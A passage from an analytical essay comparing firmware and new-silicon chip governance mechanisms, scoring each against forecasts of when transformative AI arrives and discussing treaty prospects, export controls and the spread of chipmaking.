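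A mandate may also never pass. The model assumes that governments will use whatever engineers finish. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives its author's own probabilities, which he calls intuitive and unreliable:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| United States requires location verification for exported chips before 2028 | about 50% |
| European Union requires some hardware-enabled mechanism before 2029 | about 25% |
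| Allied countries coordinate on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware by 2030 | about 35% |
| United States and China sign an AI treaty involving such mechanisms by 2030 | about 15% |

Using the 50% for firmware and the 35% for silicon would turn the weighted tie into a lead for firmware, 0.13 to 0.09. The first probability should probably be higher now that the Chip Security Act is in the final defence package. The third covers agreements to develop hardware as well as to deploy it, so the probability of an actual requirement is lower.

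The author thinks the chance of a US–China treaty by 2030 would double to 30% if tamper-evident hardware were available by 2029, because governments are more likely to sign a treaty they can verify. Part of that increase may not be caused by the hardware, which is more likely to exist if governments already care about chip governance. But if even half of the increase is causal, a working prototype is worth more than its score suggests.

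Chip governance rules also have to last until transformative AI arrives. Ord calculates from Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast that transformative AI had a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. On those figures, an executive rule that the next president dropped would have at most a 28% chance of being in force when transformative AI arrived.

Faster AI could shorten the wait for new chips when time is short. If AI made design twice as fast from the start of 2027, the first governed chips could be installed in January 2029, and silicon's score with equal importance would rise from 0.34 to 0.41. A fourfold speed-up could bring installation forward to July 2028 and raise the score to about 0.59. But nobody has designed a whole AI chip that quickly, and a speed-up that arrived with automated research would come too late to help. Politics could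 also speed up deployment or prevent it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists both possibilities, with frightened governments rushing the hardware out or rising tension or disasters preventing it, without predicting which effect would be stronger.

The model assigns silicon no value if AI arrives in 2028, although governed chips could still be useful afterwards. If a third of the benefit of control comes two years after arrival and the rest at arrival, firmware's scores stay the same because its coverage doesn't change. Silicon then scores about 0.46 with either set of importance weights, which breaks the tie. If AI improves very quickly on existing chips, the later third of the benefit is worth nothing and the original scores apply.

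The scores are unsuitable for evaluating a strict treaty. If coverage below 95% is worthless, firmware scores zero, and silicon, which helps only in the 2035 case, scores 0.18. Even 0.18 is too high, because the old chips would still exist. Multiplying strength by coverage also cannot represent a feature that works only in combination with inspections or taps.

### Choices for people who expect 2027, 2030 or 2040

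The next table gives the scores for three people who have different beliefs about the arrival date, each of whom allows for being wrong. The probabilities are illustrative and cover arrival at the end of 2027, 2030, 2035 and 2040. Importance is equal at all dates, firmware is ready in January 2028, and the crash programme ships in October 2028.

| Belief | Probabilities | Firmware | Silicon, crash programme | Silicon from January 2030 | Silicon from January 2032 |
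|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 2027 | 60/20/10/10 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Mostly 2030 | 10/60/20/10 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Mostly 2040 | 5/10/25/60 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Silicon is more useful than firmware even to someone who expects 2027, which may make the first row surprising. A firmware licence needs at least 12 months, so firmware would miss the end of 2027, as silicon would. Both features would help only if this person is wrong about the date, and in those cases silicon is much better. If they are right, they have to rely on what already works: Fleet Intelligence, cloud billing records, electricity data, inspectors and, if necessary, disconnecting the power. These need decisions more than engineering, so this person should spend most of their effort on politics. They should also want a slowdown more than any chip feature. If an agreement delayed every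 arrival date in the 50/30/20 example by two years while chip sales carried on as before, silicon's score would rise from 0.34 to 0.70. Most of that gain would be lost if the agreement also stopped companies from buying chips.

Someone who expects 2030 has the most to gain from speed. A two-year slip cuts the score of new silicon by more than half, compared with about 7% for someone who expects 2040. Expecting 2030 therefore gives the strongest case for starting a chip project in January 2027 and paying extra to overlap its steps. The crash programme scores 0.74, against 0.67 for an ordinary project that goes well and ships in June 2029. But if haste cut the strength of the feature from 0.9 to 0.8, the crash programme would score 0.66 and lose its advantage. A sensible compromise is to speed up the decisions and paperwork, which does not weaken security, without rushing the testing. This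 person should also want firmware while waiting for the new silicon, because a 2028 or 2029 arrival is quite possible on their view, and should not count on new silicon to verify a strict treaty by 2030.

Someone who expects arrival in 2040 has time to get the design right and, based on arrival date alone, little reason to hurry. At recent growth rates, even a project that began in January 2033 and took as long as the slow case would cover about 90% of the world's compute by the end of 2039.

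If chipmakers outside the rule supplied half of the world's compute by 2035, silicon's score for someone who expects AI in 2040 would fall from 0.82 to about 0.44, a far larger loss than any delay in the table would cause. Ansari's worry that chipmaking will spread applies most to this person. Ord adds that export controls could backfire by 2035, after China has had 13 years of strong incentive to build its own chip industry, and that an invasion of Taiwan could cut the West off from its main supplier. One of the Forethought researchers gives China a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage if AI arrives in 2045, compared with 10% if it arrives in 2027. A person with long timelines should therefore care most about designs that Chinese engineers can inspect and Chinese chipmakers might adopt, and about getting them into a common standard before American leverage weakens. On this view, it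 would be a mistake to spend everything on firmware for today's Nvidia chips, though a cheap location check is still worth having now against smugglers.

Most forecasters' beliefs fall between these cases, and they should usually support both firmware and new silicon. They disagree mainly about how much to pay for speed. Someone whose expected date moves from 2040 to 2030 should become much more willing to pay for an early chip, while someone whose date moves from 2030 to 2027 should shift effort towards inspections and a slowdown. New evidence about AI progress can therefore justify changing the budget without cancelling the chip programme, provided the programme has already begun.
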